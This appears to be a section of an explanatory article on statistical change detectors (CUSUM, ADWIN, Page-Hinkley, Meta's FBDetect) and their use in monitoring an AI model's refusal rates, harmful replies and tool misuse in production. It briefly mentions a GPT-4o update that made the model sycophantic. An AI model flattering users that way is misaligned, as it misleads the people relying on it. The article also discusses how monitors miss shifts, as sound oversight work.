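Fifteen of the 21 false alarms were cost shifts, in which programmers had moved code from one function to another, raising the second function's share but not total use. Refusal rates for individual topics can shift in the same way if the program that sorts requests starts putting overdose questions under "self-harm" instead of "medicines". Meta checks the total for a group of related functions, and a team could similarly check the combined refusal rate for neighboring topics.

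Missed regressions are harder to count because, as Yoon and colleagues point out, programmers would probably also overlook a very small regression that FBDetect missed. FrontFaaS had four performance incidents in 2023, and FBDetect detected two of them. Of the other two, one involved a metric that nobody had connected to FBDetect, and the other was unrelated to any code or configuration change.

Their comparison with Yahoo's EGADS, an older set of detectors, has a related weakness. It included only real regressions that FBDetect had reported, and the authors assumed that FBDetect had missed none. The best EGADS method with an acceptable false alarm rate missed 84 percent of these regressions.

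*Detecting Tiny Performance Regressions at Hyperscale* (Wang, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion system called ServiceLab, which replays recorded production requests to the old and new versions of a program before release. The old version works like a control series. Machines of the same nominal type still differed, but in millions of experiments, two machines gave results as consistent as one machine's when they matched in instance type, processor architecture, kernel version and data center region, with a processor speed boost turned off. Differences between machines could also affect a frozen control model, because Kaplan's results varied between server instances too.

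### Monitoring in medicine

Surgical deaths, like refusals, are yes-or-no events with a known normal rate. According to *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026), monitoring these deaths was the first major field use of CUSUMs designed for such events. A method developed by Steiner and colleagues in 2000 tracks whether the death rate among a surgeon's patients has moved away from an acceptable level. It adjusts for each patient's risk, so a surgeon who takes on sicker patients does not automatically trigger an alarm.

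The same adjustment would suit production traffic. Suppose the team has estimated from past data that the model refuses a certain request with probability p, and wants to detect a doubling of the odds of refusal. Each request then changes the CUSUM by

ln(2/(1 + p)) if the model refuses, and −ln(1 + p) if it does not.

The table applies this to the earlier topic example.

| Request | Change after a refusal | Change after no refusal | Average if the model is unchanged |
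|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive topic (p = 0.20) | +0.51 | −0.18 | −0.044 |
| Any other topic (p = 0.01) | +0.68 | −0.01 | −0.003 |

A refusal on an ordinary topic adds more to the CUSUM than one on a sensitive topic because it is less likely. If the sensitive topic's share of requests grows and the model stays the same, the raw refusal rate rises, but the CUSUM tends to fall. The adjustment uses each request as it arrives, without waiting for a daily rate. Like reweighting, it fails if requests change in ways that the estimated probabilities don't capture.

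**When the prediction changes the outcome.** Hospitals also use models that predict which patients will deteriorate, and in 2022 Feng and colleagues recommended monitoring them with control charts and related methods. This monitoring is difficult because clinicians act on the predictions. Suppose 30 percent of patients in a high-risk group would have a complication without treatment, and treatment halves the risk. If clinicians treat 20 percent of the group, the complication rate is 27 percent. If they come to trust the model and treat 80 percent, the rate falls to 18 percent. The model then appears to overestimate risk, although its predictions are as good as before.

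Clinicians leave mostly low-risk patients untreated, and their choices change over time, so looking only at untreated patients doesn't solve the problem. In a second paper from 2022, Feng and colleagues showed that a CUSUM can still be valid if it monitors performance among patients with similar characteristics. This method requires either that treated and untreated patients with the same characteristics would have had similar outcomes without treatment, or that the selection bias stays constant. In their simulations, too much trust in the model could delay detection of a real decline.

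Safeguards around language models create a similar problem. If a provider's filter starts to block more of the risky requests before they reach the model, the model's rate of harmful replies in production will fall even if the model hasn't improved. A hospital can't find out what would have happened to the same patient without treatment, but a provider can send a blocked request to the model in a test environment and grade the reply.

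### Detectors for data streams

Research on data streams deals with models that keep learning as new examples arrive. The drift detectors used in this research usually monitor a model's errors and signal when the model should discard old data or retrain.

The Page-Hinkley test is the running CUSUM from an earlier section, except that it measures deviations from a running average instead of a fixed baseline. This makes slow drift harder to detect. If the refusal rate rises linearly, the running average rises half as fast, so the deviation is half as large as it would be from a fixed baseline.

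ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Bifet and Gavaldà introduced in 2007, keeps a window of recent values and considers many ways to split it into an older and a newer part. It drops the older part when the two averages differ by more than

ε = √(ln(4n/δ)/(2m)), where 1/m = 1/n_0 + 1/n_1

Here n_0 and n_1 are the numbers of values in the two parts, n is their total, and δ is the accepted false alarm probability. The window grows while nothing changes and shrinks after a change, so the team doesn't have to choose a window length.

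The formula works for any values between 0 and 1, which makes it very conservative for uncommon behaviors. With 45,000 responses split in half and δ = 0.05, ε is 2.6 percentage points. A second version, which uses the measured variance, lowers this to about 1.2 points at a refusal rate of 5 percent. An ordinary test of two halves fixed in advance would need a difference of only 0.4 points, but it would allow just one check. With this much data, neither version could detect tool misuse doubling from 1 to 2 per 10,000, because a change of 0.01 points is far too small.

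ADWIN's guarantee also assumes independent values. Žliobaitė, Bifet and colleagues showed the trouble this assumption causes in a widely used dataset of Australian electricity prices, where the task is to predict whether the price will go up or down. Always guessing the more common label is right about 58 percent of the time, but repeating the previous label is right about 85 percent because the labels are strongly autocorrelated. A model can therefore be 84 percent accurate and still do worse than repeating the previous label.

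Autocorrelation also distorts comparisons between detectors. Researchers often judged a detector by the accuracy of a model that restarted after every alarm. In 2017, Bifet showed that a fake detector, which signals a change at regular intervals without looking at the data, can also improve accuracy. Each restart makes the model rely on recent examples, which is close to repeating the last label. A detector can therefore score well by raising many false alarms.

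Ranking refusal monitors on real logs by how well they predict the next day's refusal rate could repeat the same mistake. If the request mix stays similar from day to day, copying today's rate would predict tomorrow's well but would not show whether the model has changed. Simulated series with a known change, as in the experiment proposed earlier, avoid this problem.

### Graders and change logs

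A refusal rate depends on a grader model's judgment, unlike processor samples, surgical deaths and electricity prices, and none of the filters described above would catch a change in the grader. The resulting shift would last, so Meta's filter for temporary changes wouldn't remove it. It would have no weekly cycle, and it could affect every topic at once, so it wouldn't look like a cost shift. Medical risk adjustment wouldn't remove it either. The team would still need to regrade old answers or use a control series.

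FBDetect's search for causes would be easier to copy. After an alarm, it checks the code and configuration changes that Meta deployed just before the shift and ranks them by how closely they relate to the shift. It suggested causes for 75 of the 217 reports, and programmers confirmed that the suggestions included the right cause in 71 of those cases. A monitoring team could log every change to its grader, probes, topic categories and request settings, and compare the dates with each alarm.

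An outside team's log would lack the provider's unannounced changes, such as the GPT-4o update that made the model sycophantic. Even Meta, which has its own deployment records, can't always identify the cause of a regression. Yoon and colleagues examined 61 real regressions that FBDetect had not explained and found that 28 had no clear single cause, most often because a new feature had brought many code changes at once. Gradual drift would be even harder to match to a logged change because it has no clear starting date.
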